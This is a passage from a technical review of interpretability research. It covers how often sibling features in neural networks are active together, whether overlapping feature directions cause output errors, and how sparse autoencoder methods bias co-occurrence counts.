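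Language-specific features are nearly mutually exclusive on text in a single language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found latents that activate mainly in one language, mostly in the middle and later layers.

The most direct evidence on mixed sentences comes from Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. For each of several languages, they generated five simple sentences ending in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. They measured the average activation of each language's latents at that noun, mainly in Gemma 2 2B.

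When a sentence began in Spanish, the Spanish latent activated more strongly on French and Korean nouns, though still less than on Spanish nouns. The French latent also activated less on French nouns, and the Korean latent less on Korean nouns. Both effects were larger in deeper layers and larger for French than for Korean. The model therefore seems to shift a foreign noun partway towards the language of the sentence, which may leave both latents weakly active.

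These are averages over nouns, however, so they do not give a co-occurrence rate. If half the French nouns activated only the Spanish latent and the other half only the French one, both latents would still have nonzero averages. The French and Korean results also compare a noun in a sentence with the same noun on its own, so some of the fall could come from adding context of any kind.

Closely related languages may also share latents. In six layers, the second-ranked latent for French was also one of the top two for Spanish, presumably because it responds to something the two languages have in common. Counting that latent as a French feature would make French and Spanish appear to co-occur in ordinary Spanish text.

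A related pattern appears when a model switches language by mistake. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) collected answers that unexpectedly switched to Chinese and tracked the Chinese latent over the tokens before the switch. Its value before the ReLU was higher at the last of these tokens than at earlier ones. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports the same rise in five models. Subtracting the Chinese latent's direction at that last token made switching less common, while subtracting an English latent's direction had little effect.

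This shows that a Chinese feature can strengthen during text in another language, but the feature may predict the next word rather than describe the current one. The current token being Thai does not rule out the next one being Chinese. Values before the ReLU can also rise without becoming positive, which would leave the latent inactive.

Deng and colleagues then trained models to keep the latents for unwanted languages low, which in effect enforces exclusivity. For Gemma-2-2B, the share of answers that unexpectedly included Korean fell from 3.45% with ordinary training to 0.73%. Performance on multilingual tests stayed the same or improved, so those tests apparently did not require these features to be active together.

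Whole questions in mixed language give weaker evidence. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used ten models to compare mixed questions with their English versions and with versions in one of nine other languages. Their measure is positive when a mixed question's vector is closer to that of the English version and negative when it is closer to that of the other-language version. It averaged +0.246 for questions with English grammar and some foreign words, and −0.320 for questions with foreign grammar and some English words.

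Park and colleagues averaged the vectors over all the tokens in a question. Even if each English word activated only an English feature and each Korean word only a Korean one, the average would lie between the English and Korean versions, so an intermediate average does not show that both features were active at any one token.

Their accuracy results give a rough test of whether mixing languages is itself harmful. On a scale from 0 to 100, answers averaged 14.8 for English questions, 11.3 for mixed questions with English grammar, 8.7 for mixed questions with foreign grammar, and 6.7 for questions entirely in the other language. If interference between languages caused many errors, mixed questions should score lower than both unmixed versions. That happened in only three of the ten models, only with foreign grammar, and by small margins. Mixing seems to lower accuracy compared with English,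 but much of the drop may reflect the models' weaker knowledge of the other languages.

### Documents in two genres and items in two categories

No study appears to measure the features for two genres token by token in a document that combines them. The neurons of Gurnee and colleagues described earlier suggest that such features could either stay exclusive or overlap. Code neurons that stop firing inside comments would keep code and prose exclusive even in one file, but a French neuron that also fires on French names in text in another language would make two language features overlap.

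Direct evidence on interference is also lacking for items that belong to two sibling categories, such as a houseboat. Attention cannot prevent interference here by keeping the categories at separate tokens, because both apply to the same object.

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, come closest with images of single objects, each in one of three colours and one of three shapes. For each colour and shape, they averaged the vectors produced by CLIP, an image and text model. The colour averages were roughly orthogonal to the shape averages but not to one another. They conclude that values of different attributes, such as "red" and "sphere", can combine by addition, but two colours cannot.

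No object in these images had two colours, though, so the experiment could not test such a combination. The overlap between colours may come partly from the method, because Stein and colleagues first subtracted the overall average from every vector. If three colours are equally common, their average vectors must then add up to zero, and if these have equal lengths, each pair must have a cosine of −0.5. That would be true even if the model had originally stored the colours in orthogonal directions.

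If a model did store three colours this way, an object that was both red and blue would give each colour half its proper reading, as with the three features at 120° described earlier. But the model may not need to combine two features for a familiar item. It can learn a separate feature for "houseboat", as it can for any common word, and attach the facts about houses and boats to that. The model has no such feature for unfamiliar combinations, so they are more likely to require both siblings at once.

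## When overlap between features shows up as errors in the output

Interference inside a network does no harm if later layers remove it, so harmful interference should be visible in the output. Image generators sometimes draw both senses of an ambiguous word, which looks like interference between sibling features. Language models also fail more often when combining concepts whose directions are close together. Neither result shows that the overlap causes the errors.

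### Both senses in one picture

When prompted with "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium", OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew both the animal and a baseball bat in 11 of 12 images. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, tried 17 prompts of this kind and found both senses of the ambiguous word in about 80% of the images. However, they wrote the prompts to bring out the effect. Only "bass" and "date" produced it without added context, and a more explicit prompt about a "fruit bat" produced only the animal.

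White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, proposed an explanation based on CLIP, which encodes DALL-E 2's prompts. They suggested that CLIP represents an ambiguous word as a sum of its senses, as Arora and colleagues had found for older word vectors, and that the image generator then draws everything in the sum. They could not inspect DALL-E 2, so they tested Stable Diffusion, a smaller open model that also uses CLIP. Both are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the encoded prompt.

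In their first experiment, White and Cotterell averaged the encodings of two prompts, such as "dog" and "lake", and generated 30 images from each average. Over nine pairs, 41.5% of the images contained both things, 55.2% contained one and 3.3% contained neither. No image generated from a single prompt contained both. They only reported pairs for which the method had worked, so the typical rate of images with both things is probably lower. Even among these pairs, the number ranged from 5 of 30 for "bear" and "hat" to 22 of 30 for "cat" and "tree".

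Sibling concepts gave different results. Averaging "cat" and "dog" produced a hybrid animal, and averaging an all-black cat with an all-white one produced a black-and-white cat. Averaging a red wall with a blue wall usually produced a wall in one colour and another object, such as a door, in the other. White and Cotterell suggest that unrelated concepts have nearly orthogonal directions, while "cat" and "dog" share some of the same space.

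This is roughly what interference between siblings should look like, but they did not measure the angles, and there is another explanation. A dog and a lake fit easily into one picture as subject and setting, whereas a cat and a dog compete to be the subject, so the generator might blend them even if their directions were orthogonal. A fairer comparison would use two unrelated things that compete for the same role, such as "cat" and "teapot".

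In the second experiment, White and Cotterell edited the vectors of six ambiguous words. They estimated a direction for each sense from handwritten sentences, removed both senses from a word's vector, and added one back. The unedited prompt "a bass" gave 16 images of instruments and 14 of fish. After the vector was edited towards the instrument, the prompt gave 29 instruments and 1 fish, and after it was edited towards the fish, 3 instruments and 27 fish. The senses in the vector therefore affect which images the generator produces.

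The edits did less to prevent double images. Across all 14 prompts, both senses appeared in 26 of 420 images (6%) before editing and 37 of 840 (4%) afterwards. "A bat" had produced only the animal before editing, but editing towards the sports equipment created eight double images.

These double images are better evidence that sibling features can be active together than that their overlap causes errors. If two senses had opposite directions, they should cancel, and other overlaps could produce a blend or a false reading of something else. A picture with a recognisable animal and a recognisable baseball bat suggests that the generator recovered both senses well, but it used both when the prompt called for only one.

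Newer image generators still make this mistake, though much less often than the DALL-E 2 prompts suggest. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) gave 171 ambiguous words, each on its own, to 11 open models, including versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. Viewers saw more than one sense in about 5% of the images. The rate was zero for "tie" and 59.5% for "heel". Some of these images may not be errors, since a picture of a foot in a high-heeled shoe naturally shows two kinds of heel.

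Kaskov and colleagues also found no correlation between a model's size and its rate of double images. This counts against White and Cotterell's earlier suggestion that larger models might produce more of them because they have room to keep unlikely senses. Asking a language model to expand each word into a fuller description lowered one generator's rate slightly, from 5.5% to 5.0% by human judgement.

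### Why text could hide the same mixture

A language model could hold the same mixture of senses without anyone noticing. White and Cotterell give the example of translating "a bat" into French. If the model assigns both senses equal probability, it might give "chauve-souris" (the animal) and "batte" (the sports equipment) about 50% each. It outputs only one of them, and that word becomes part of the context for the next, so the model is very unlikely to mention the other sense later. The reader sees a normal translation that may be wrong.

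A diffusion model never has to choose one sense of an ambiguous word, because the whole encoded prompt guides every denoising step. Even so, it can draw a single wrong sense more often than it draws two senses. Kaskov and colleagues translated unambiguous Russian words into ambiguous English ones and gave them to an image generator, which drew the wrong sense in 50% of images and more than one sense in 16.5%.

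The absence of double meanings in a model's text is therefore weak evidence that its sibling features exclude each other. Next-word probabilities are more informative because they show the mixture before one word is selected. If the model processes both senses correctly, the French words for the two senses should share nearly all the probability. Interference could instead lower the probability of both and raise that of a word that fits neither sense.

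### Predicting errors from the angles between concepts

Lu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested whether overlap between concepts predicts which combinations of them a language model will get wrong. Their measure, compositional interference (CI), starts from the set S of features that a task needs. If feature i has direction a_i, then

CI = max over i in S of (1/|S|) · Σ_{j≠i} |cos(a_i, a_j)|.

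Each feature's score is the sum of its absolute cosines with all the others, divided by the number of features. CI is the largest score. Suppose a task needs features A, B and C, with cosines of 0.3 between A and B, 0.1 between A and C, and 0 between B and C. The sums are 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, so CI is 0.4/3, or about 0.13.

Lu and colleagues expect errors because, with noise, the guarantees of compressed sensing weaken as overlap grows. They assume that a language model's later layers decode imperfectly and so make more mistakes when CI is high.

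Despite its name, CI measures overlap rather than interference, because it leaves out how strongly each feature is active. It also doesn't distinguish features with almost opposite directions, which cancel, from features with almost identical directions, which strengthen each other. In two of the language models, accuracy did not rise steadily as CI fell among the combinations with the highest CI. Lu and colleagues suggest that some of the overlap in those combinations may be helpful, as Prieto and colleagues found for "December" and "Christmas".

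They estimated each concept's direction from separate inputs, so they could predict errors without running the model on the combined task. They first grouped similar prompts and subtracted each group's average vector, because the angles between directions otherwise mostly reflected the type of prompt.

### Small networks trained on commands

The first tests used SCAN, an artificial task in which a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Lu and colleagues trained transformers with 8 to 64 dimensions on 4% to 80% of the distinct commands, keeping the total number of training examples at 100,000. They then tested the networks on new commands.

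When training included few distinct commands, the concepts' directions clustered by role, with actions such as "jump" separate from modifiers such as "twice". With more commands, the directions spread out more evenly. Accuracy also improved; in the 12-dimensional network, it rose from 70% at 4% coverage to 96% at 8%. More varied training could cause both changes, so this alone does not show that overlap matters. A better test is whether CI predicts which commands a given network gets wrong.

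To test this, Lu and colleagues ranked the commands from highest to lowest CI and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which is larger when failures come earlier in the ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores about the same as the failure rate. CI did better than random in all 11 settings with enough failures to measure. The gain was largest in the 12-dimensional network at 4% coverage, where CI scored 0.459 and a random ranking would score 0.297.

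Longer commands are harder and contain more concepts, but CI generally still predicted errors among commands with the same number of concepts. In 11 of 13 settings, CI also correlated more strongly with errors than the frequency of the concepts in training did. It correlated more strongly than how often the concepts occurred together in 11 of 13 settings as well.

Another control used 75 networks trained on identical data from different random starting points. If angles matter in their own right, each network's CI should predict its failures better than the other networks' CI values do. On average, a network's own ranking predicted its failures better than 41 of the 74 others did, compared with 37 expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant but small. Most of CI's predictive power may therefore come from the data the networks share, but these networks failed on only about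 1.5% of commands, so their rankings are noisy.

### Two-step questions and facts in other languages

Lu and colleagues then tested larger language models on questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions for which the model could answer each part separately, so that its failures came from combining the parts.

They also asked for facts in ten languages other than English. Here, one concept was the fact, taken from an English prompt, and the other was the language. They represented each language by a set of orthogonal directions covering most of the variation in a sample of its text, so CI mainly measures how much the fact's vector lies along those directions.

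The table shows the results for two-step questions and the range of results for facts in other languages.

| Task | Model | Random ranking | CI ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-step questions | OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-step questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch (largest gain) | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
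| Facts in Japanese | Llama-2-7B | 0.398 | 0.412 |
| Facts in Chinese (only loss) | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

Across three models and ten languages, CI beat a random ranking in 29 of 30 cases, and the gain was statistically significant in 28. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model learned many facts directly from Chinese text, so it may not need to combine an English fact with a separate representation of the language.

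This result is consistent, but CI leaves most errors unexplained. For two-step questions in Llama-3.2-3B, its correlation with correctness was −0.21, so it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in correctness.

The result also depends on subtracting the average vector for each type of prompt. Without that step, the correlation was +0.18, so more overlap went with better answers. Lu and colleagues explain that types of prompt differ in their typical angles and difficulty, which can hide the relationship within each type, and their analysis of separate types supports this. Still, anyone applying CI to a new task would have to group prompts well, because a poor grouping could reverse the conclusion.

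### What the correlation leaves open

Directions may be close for reasons that also make a question hard. Concepts with similar meanings may have similar directions and be easy to confuse however the network stores them. A model trained on little text about a subject may also represent it poorly and have learned little about combining it with anything else. The SCAN controls partly address the second possibility, but the tests on large models had no equivalent controls because Lu and colleagues lacked counts from the training data.

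The language results are also hard to interpret because a group of directions that covers most of the variation in Spanish text will include much of what the texts are about, as well as the language they are in. High CI could therefore mean that a fact resembles common subjects in the sample, rather than that it overlaps with a feature for the language.

CI also does not show that two features are active at the same token. It takes their directions from separate prompts, and a model answering a two-step question could process the parts at different positions or layers. The angle between the directions would then matter much less, as it does when a model stores people's attributes on separate tokens.

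The concepts in these tests are also seldom exclusive siblings. "Author of" and "birth year of" are meant to work together, as are a fact and the language of the question asking for it. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions about training, a model that handles new combinations reliably must represent values of different attributes, such as "red" and "square", in orthogonal directions. This requirement doesn't apply to values of the same attribute, such as "red" and "blue". A model could therefore have heavily overlapping siblings and still combine other concepts well, with problems arising only when an input contains both siblings.

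Some SCAN errors do seem to involve siblings, but CI would miss their overlap because it compares only the concepts that are present. Lu and colleagues noticed that networks sometimes responded to "jump twice" with three jumps. "Twice" and "thrice" are alternatives, and only "twice" is in the command, so if overlap between them caused the error, this would be alternating interference. The network may instead not have learned the difference between the two words.

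### What an intervention would have to change

An experiment to show that overlap causes errors would have to change the overlap between two features while keeping their strengths, their meanings and the training data the same. An experimenter could remove the interference term, c·x_B, from the reading the next layer uses for A, while leaving the reading of B unchanged. If interference caused a wrong answer, removing it should often correct the answer, and removing a random amount of the same size should not. Adding the same interference to questions the model answers correctly should create similar errors.

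Small networks allow a second test. An experimenter could train SCAN networks on the same commands, but with a penalty on the cosine between their representations of two concepts, such as "jump" and "twice". If overlap causes errors, the penalty should decrease them mainly on commands that contain both concepts. Control networks with a penalty on a different pair would show whether the penalty helps more generally. Testing exclusive siblings would also require inputs that call for both at once.

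White and Cotterell's sense editing comes close to the first test, but it changes the strength of each sense rather than the interference between them. Before adding the direction for the desired sense to a word's vector, they removed the overlap, meaning the part that pointed towards the other sense. Repeating the edits without this step, with the desired sense at the same strength, would show whether overlap alone can make the unwanted sense appear in the picture, but they did not report that comparison.

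## Measuring how often features co-occur from model activations

The harm from interference between sibling features depends on how often both are active. The examples so far have assumed a rate, such as one in twenty. Researchers can estimate the real rate by running text through a model and counting. However, they cannot see the model's features directly, so they usually count SAE latents, and the SAE affects which latents fire together. The definition of chance matters at least as much, because the same count can be five times the chance level under one definition and a quarter of it under another.

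### Counting pairs

To count co-occurrences, a researcher passes text through the model, applies an SAE to the vector at each token, and marks every latent whose activation exceeds a threshold. For each pair of latents, the researcher counts the tokens, or longer blocks of text, in which both are marked, and compares this count with the count expected if the two fired independently.

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) measured how often about 16,000 latents in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b co-occurred in 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large public text collection. They counted a latent as firing if its activation was above 1, and two latents as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens.

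For any two latents, let m₁₁ be the number of tokens (or blocks) where both fire, m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers where only one does, and m₀₀ the number where neither does. The Jaccard index, which appeared earlier, is

m₁₁ / (m₁₁ + m₁₀ + m₀₁).

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables:

φ = (m₁₁·m₀₀ − m₁₀·m₀₁) / √[(m₁₁ + m₁₀)(m₀₁ + m₀₀)(m₁₁ + m₀₁)(m₁₀ + m₀₀)].

It is 0 if the latents fire independently, 1 if they always fire together, and negative if they fire together less often than expected by chance. The table gives both measures for two latents that each fire on 100 of 10,000 tokens, so by chance we would expect them to fire together on one token.

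| Tokens where both fire | Jaccard index | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.010 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.040 |
| 67 | 0.504 | 0.667 |

Neither measure is good at detecting exclusivity between rare latents. Two latents that each fire on a share p of tokens and never fire together have a φ of −p/(1 − p), which is −0.43 when p is 30% but only −0.01 when p is 1%. For rare latents, a φ near zero could therefore mean independence or perfect exclusivity.

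Small samples make this worse. If two independent latents are expected to fire together once in a sample, there is about a 37% chance that they never do. The expected count has to be about three before a count of zero is reasonably strong evidence that the latents are exclusive. For latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens, that takes three million tokens, and more in practice because neighbouring tokens are not independent samples.

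Li and colleagues also tried three other measures. The simple matching coefficient is the share of tokens on which the two latents agree, including those where neither fires. It is about 0.98 in every row of the table except the last, so it is of little use for rare latents. The Dice coefficient always ranks pairs in the same order as the Jaccard index. The overlap coefficient is the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which the rarer one fires, so it equals 1 whenever a child never fires without its parent.

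Very common latents also inflate raw co-occurrence rates. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that many latents fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. A latent that fires on 40% of tokens will fire on about 40% of the tokens where any unrelated latent fires, so a high raw rate is meaningful only when compared with the rate expected by chance. The paper also finds evidence that these latents track real information in the model, so leaving them out is hard to justify.

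### Chance within the parent

Sibling features tend to appear in the same contexts because each requires their parent. For example, January and February are both more likely in text about dates than in text about cooking. Comparing their co-occurrence rate with the rate expected under independence across all text therefore mixes up how often the parent appears with whether the siblings exclude each other when it does.

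Suppose the two latents in the table are siblings that both fire on five tokens, and their parent applies on only 500 of the 10,000 tokens. Each sibling then fires on a fifth of the parent's tokens.

| Tokens counted | Coincidences by chance | Coincidences observed | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1 | 5 | +0.04 |
| The 500 where the parent applies | 20 | 5 | −0.19 |

The siblings coincide five times as often as expected by chance over all text, but only a quarter as often as expected by chance within the parent. The Jaccard index is 0.026 in both rows because it ignores tokens where neither latent fires, but its chance value rises from 0.005 over all text to 0.11 within the parent.

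A similar calculation applies to a whole group of siblings. Suppose a parent has n children, each of which fires with probability 1/n when the parent does, independently of the others. The chance that none fires is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, and the chance that exactly one does is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹. Both approach 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows, so two or more children fire about 26% of the time that the parent does. This figure hardly depends on the number of siblings, since it is already 25% for two.

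This 26% is the right baseline for testing whether siblings exclude each other. If two or more siblings fire in 10% of the parent's appearances, they are considerably more exclusive than chance, even though 10% may be far above the rate expected if they fired independently across all text. A rate of 26% would be no sign of exclusivity.

The figure expected by chance depends on how many siblings are active on average. With many siblings, it is 9% if an average of half a sibling is active per appearance, and 59% if the average is two. For real latents with unequal rates, a researcher can estimate it by shuffling each latent's firings among the parent's tokens and counting again.

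Chanin and Garriga-Alonso faced the same arithmetic in their artificial dataset, where only one sibling can stay active. They raised the siblings' initial firing rates because, with five siblings that each fire 20% of the time, switching off the extra ones would reduce each one's rate to about 13%.

The co-occurrence rate over all text still matters for deciding which features should share a direction. The siblings in the example co-occur less often than chance when their parent is active, but they are worse candidates for sharing a direction than two unrelated features of the same frequency because they co-occur more often over all text.

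### Do latents that co-occur lie close together?

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether latents that fire in the same blocks also have similar directions. They grouped latents by co-occurrence alone. With two groups, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

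They then regrouped the latents by the cosines between their directions and compared the two groupings. They also trained a classifier to predict a latent's co-occurrence group from its direction. Both tests beat randomised controls, by 954 and 74 standard deviations respectively, so the match is not an accident, but these figures don't measure how close it is. Of the five measures, φ gave the best match.

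This fits what Prieto and colleagues found for words in Wikipedia, where correlated features pointed in similar directions. It is much less informative about siblings such as the months, because two or three groups covering 16,000 latents can only reflect broad topics, and all the months would probably fall in the same group.

The block length also makes the result hard to apply to interference, which happens at single tokens. Suppose two siblings each fire on 1% of tokens, spread at random, but never on the same token. Each would appear in about 92% of 256-token blocks, and both in about 85%. Real latents fire in bursts, which lowers these figures, but long blocks will still make siblings look far less exclusive than they are at single tokens.

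The SAE may also produce some of the closeness, for example by splitting one feature into several latents with similar directions that fire in similar text. A different training method can instead produce directions that co-occur but are nearly orthogonal. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) describes a dictionary for images in which each concept has its own group of directions. Directions in the same group co-occurred more than directions in different groups, but their average cosine was only −0.056, against 0.000 between groups. The paper's explanation is that training always allowed a group's directions to be active together, so they spread out to cover the variety within the concept. The geometry measured from a dictionary therefore depends partly on the training method.

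### Clusters in GPT-2 Small

*SAE Latent Co-occurrence* summarises a study by Clarke, Hardik Bhatnagar and Joseph Bloom, who looked for clusters of latents that fire together in GPT-2 Small. The clusters often covered a small, interpretable subspace, such as one that tracks a token's position within a web address. Clarke published the full account in December 2024.

Some clusters were compositional, meaning that the latents combined to describe one thing. Others seemed to help the model resolve ambiguity in language, and only these suggest that rival features are active at once. If three latents together describe a position in a web address, their co-occurrence may be the normal way of representing that position, in which case it isn't a failure of exclusivity. Even in the second kind of cluster, one latent might stand for an ambiguous word itself rather than for either of its senses.

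The clusters became smaller and rarer in SAEs with more latents. Clarke suggests that this co-occurrence arises mainly in small SAEs, whose latents are coarse. If so, a count from a small SAE overstates how often the model's own features co-occur. But a larger SAE can also hide real co-occurrence, for reasons explained below, so a falling count fits either explanation.

Co-occurrence counts also depend on which SAE is used. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs for Pythia-160M that differed only in their random initialization. Their latents matched less well as the dictionaries grew, and better with longer training. A co-occurrence rate from one SAE should therefore be reported alongside the rates from several others.

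### Counts for siblings

The few available figures for sibling latents, given at the start, differ. The "they" and "he/she" latents were never active together, but many latents in the two vision models had a Jaccard index above 0.5 with their closest sibling.

An index of 0.5 is very high for siblings. If both latents are equally common, each fires on two thirds of the tokens where the other does. If n siblings fire independently, each on 1/n of the parent's appearances, the expected index is 1/(2n − 1), which is a third for two siblings and a ninth for five. These pairs co-occur far more often than chance predicts, even when counting only the parent's appearances, which supports the earlier suspicion that many are near-duplicates rather than real alternatives.

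*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, which reports these pairs, also measures co-activity in several ways, but mostly between parents and children. One measure is the share of a child's firings on which the parent also fires. Another is the share of a parent's firings on which at least one child fires. This second measure doesn't distinguish one active child from several, because the study assumes nothing about how siblings depend on each other. Recording the number of active children as well would give the figure to compare with 26%.

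No known study makes that comparison for a recognised group of sibling features in a language model, such as the months or the senses of a word. Existing tools would be enough, but the study would have to correct for the errors that the SAE introduces.

### How the sparse autoencoder changes the count

SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises or limits the number of active latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *A is for Absorption* how this can stop a general (parent) latent from firing when a more specific one does, which they call absorption. For example, an ideal SAE would have one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short", and both would fire on the word "short". But because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leave the general latent off. The reconstruction is just as good,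 with one active latent instead of two.

An experiment with four orthogonal features reproduced absorption. One feature, the parent, was active on 25% of inputs, and another, the child, was active on 5%, but only when the parent was. After training, the parent's latent fired only when the child was absent. The φ between the two features is +0.40, but between their latents it is −0.11. Absorption therefore makes the parent and child look more exclusive than they are, even though the child never occurs without the parent.

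The same thing happens in SAEs for language models. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2b, a latent that normally fires on words starting with S did not fire on "short", but a latent for "short" did. The "short" latent pointed only about a fifth as far in the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing that part of its direction removed its effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

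Absorption also distorts the baseline for siblings. If a researcher counts the parent as present only where its latent fires, the count omits tokens where a child has absorbed the parent, along with any sibling co-occurrences on those tokens. The siblings then look more exclusive than they are. Counting every token where the parent or any child fires would avoid most of this error.

Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger and sparser SAEs, which may partly explain why Clarke's clusters shrank as SAEs grew. Their estimate is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the parent latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent activates in its place. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* describes a softer form, in which the parent latent activates less strongly as its children activate more strongly. Counting only activations above a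 threshold would miss some of these weak ones.

### Siblings that merge

An SAE may also replace several siblings with one shared latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when this gives a lower loss. They also call this absorption, but here the parent absorbs the children, whereas in the "short" example the child absorbs the parent.

In their model, each child's direction is a shared parent direction plus a part of its own with length α, at right angles to everything else. Each active latent costs λ. If k children are active, the SAE can use k separate latents, with no error and a cost of kλ. It can also use one parent latent, which costs λ and leaves an error of kα², because it loses what is specific to each child. The single latent is cheaper when

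λ > α²·k/(k − 1).

With two active children, a shared latent gives a lower loss only if λ is more than 2α², and with four, only if λ is more than about 1.33α². With only one, it never does. Merging therefore lowers the loss only on inputs where siblings co-occur. These are the inputs a researcher is trying to count, so merging removes co-occurrences from the count and makes the siblings seem more exclusive than they are.

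Zhang and colleagues checked the formula on artificial data, where the switch came within 15% of the predicted penalty in all 30 settings. That test compared the losses of the two options directly, so it mostly confirms the algebra. When they trained SAEs, the switch came close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the SAEs kept a parent latent along with some latents for the children's own parts, a combination that the simple comparison leaves out.

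The evidence from Pythia-160m is more indirect. Zhang and colleagues took families of nouns from WordNet, a dictionary that organises words by meaning, and measured how much better the SAE's directions matched the parent than the children. The theory predicts a smaller gap where its threshold for merging is higher. In families not used to design the test, the correlations were −0.605 in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer 11, after controlling for family size. They did not find such correlations when they replaced each family's children with children from other families.

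An earlier preregistered test gave a correlation of +0.41, the opposite of the prediction, but most of this disappeared after controlling for family size. The theory is about the number of children active on one input, not the number in the family. In a test that varied the active number by adding together activations for one to four children, the parent direction became more active. Any sum of vectors with a shared component would do this, so the result doesn't show that siblings merge in ordinary text.

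Co-occurrence studies could still use their random families as a baseline. Comparing how often features co-occur in real families and in random groups of the same size would show whether a low count has anything to do with the features being siblings.

Partial merging can instead inflate the co-occurrence count. If the latent for A also responds somewhat to B, and the latent for B responds somewhat to A, both may fire when only one feature is active, which makes the features look less exclusive than they are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that stronger correlations in their artificial data improved reconstruction but slightly reduced how well latents detected individual features. They attribute this to SAEs mixing correlated features into one latent.

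An SAE can also learn a single latent for a combination of features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* studied small networks that stored anticorrelated features in antipodal pairs. SAEs trained on these networks learned combinations of features instead of the individual features, whatever the learning rate or sparsity setting. If an SAE had a latent for "dog and bird", the separate latents for "dog" and "bird" could both stay inactive when the two animals appeared together, and the count would again miss the co-occurrence.

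### Weak and unstable activity

A high threshold makes sibling features look more exclusive because it removes weak activity, and competing features are likely to be only weakly active when a model is uncertain. For Hanna and Mueller's ambiguous fragments, a cutoff of 1 would have missed most of the activity for either grammatical reading.

A low threshold can instead count absent features as active, because interference can push their latents slightly above zero. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths of their artificial features more variable, every type of SAE became worse at detecting when features were active, since weak activity was hard to tell from interference. Allowing more latents to fire at once helped the SAEs detect more of the true activity but also produced more false alarms.

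False positives between supposedly exclusive features can easily outnumber true co-occurrences. Suppose features A and B are each active on 1% of tokens and never co-occur, but each one's latent also fires on 5% of the other's tokens. Both latents then fire on 0.1% of tokens, about nine times the rate expected if they fired independently.

The words around a token can also switch latents off. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the latents active on a noun alone with those active on the same noun after an adjective, as in "shovel" and "yellow shovel". Typically, between 20% and 60% of the original latents stopped firing, even though they should still apply, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. More stopped as the researchers added adjectives.

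Many of these latents had been active in earlier layers, and about 80% of those were close to their firing threshold at the noun. A slightly different threshold might therefore have changed the count considerably. Bolik and colleagues doubt that interference or absorption explains most of the loss, partly because SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed similar patterns.

This instability makes features look more exclusive than they are, even when their concepts are compatible. If the latents for "shovel" and "yellow" often fail to fire together on "yellow shovel", a low co-occurrence count for "dog" and "bird" is not good evidence that those two exclude each other. A study of sibling concepts should include compatible pairs as a control, to measure how many known co-occurrences the SAE detects.

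SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active have a further bias, since each new latent that fires must displace another. The SAE drops the latents nearest the cutoff first, and these may often include latents for a second, less prominent entity.

### Tests where the truth is known

Artificial data lets experimenters measure these errors because they know which features are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on data with 16,384 features, reasoning that real SAEs also have fewer latents than the model has features. They used the F1 score to measure how well each latent detected its closest feature. Missed activity and false alarms both lower this score, and a perfect detector scores 1. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Ordinary linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

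These scores are averages over all latents, so they do not show how often the errors involve siblings. The dataset is well suited to measuring this because siblings in it never co-occur, so if the latents for two siblings are active together, the SAE must have made an error. The result might still underestimate such errors in real models, because the generator gives siblings random, nearly orthogonal directions. If siblings in a language model share directions, their latents should be harder to separate.

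Because probes scored high, they may suit groups known in advance, such as the months. A researcher could train one probe for each month and estimate its false alarms from passages that mention only a different month. This would avoid absorption and merging, though a probe can detect information the model never uses.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, also found that probes identified concepts better than SAEs. They generated sentences with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied how strongly two of these were correlated in the training data. Most methods, including probes, got worse once the correlation exceeded 0.5. Training text for the probes should therefore include many examples where the siblings appear outside their usual contexts.

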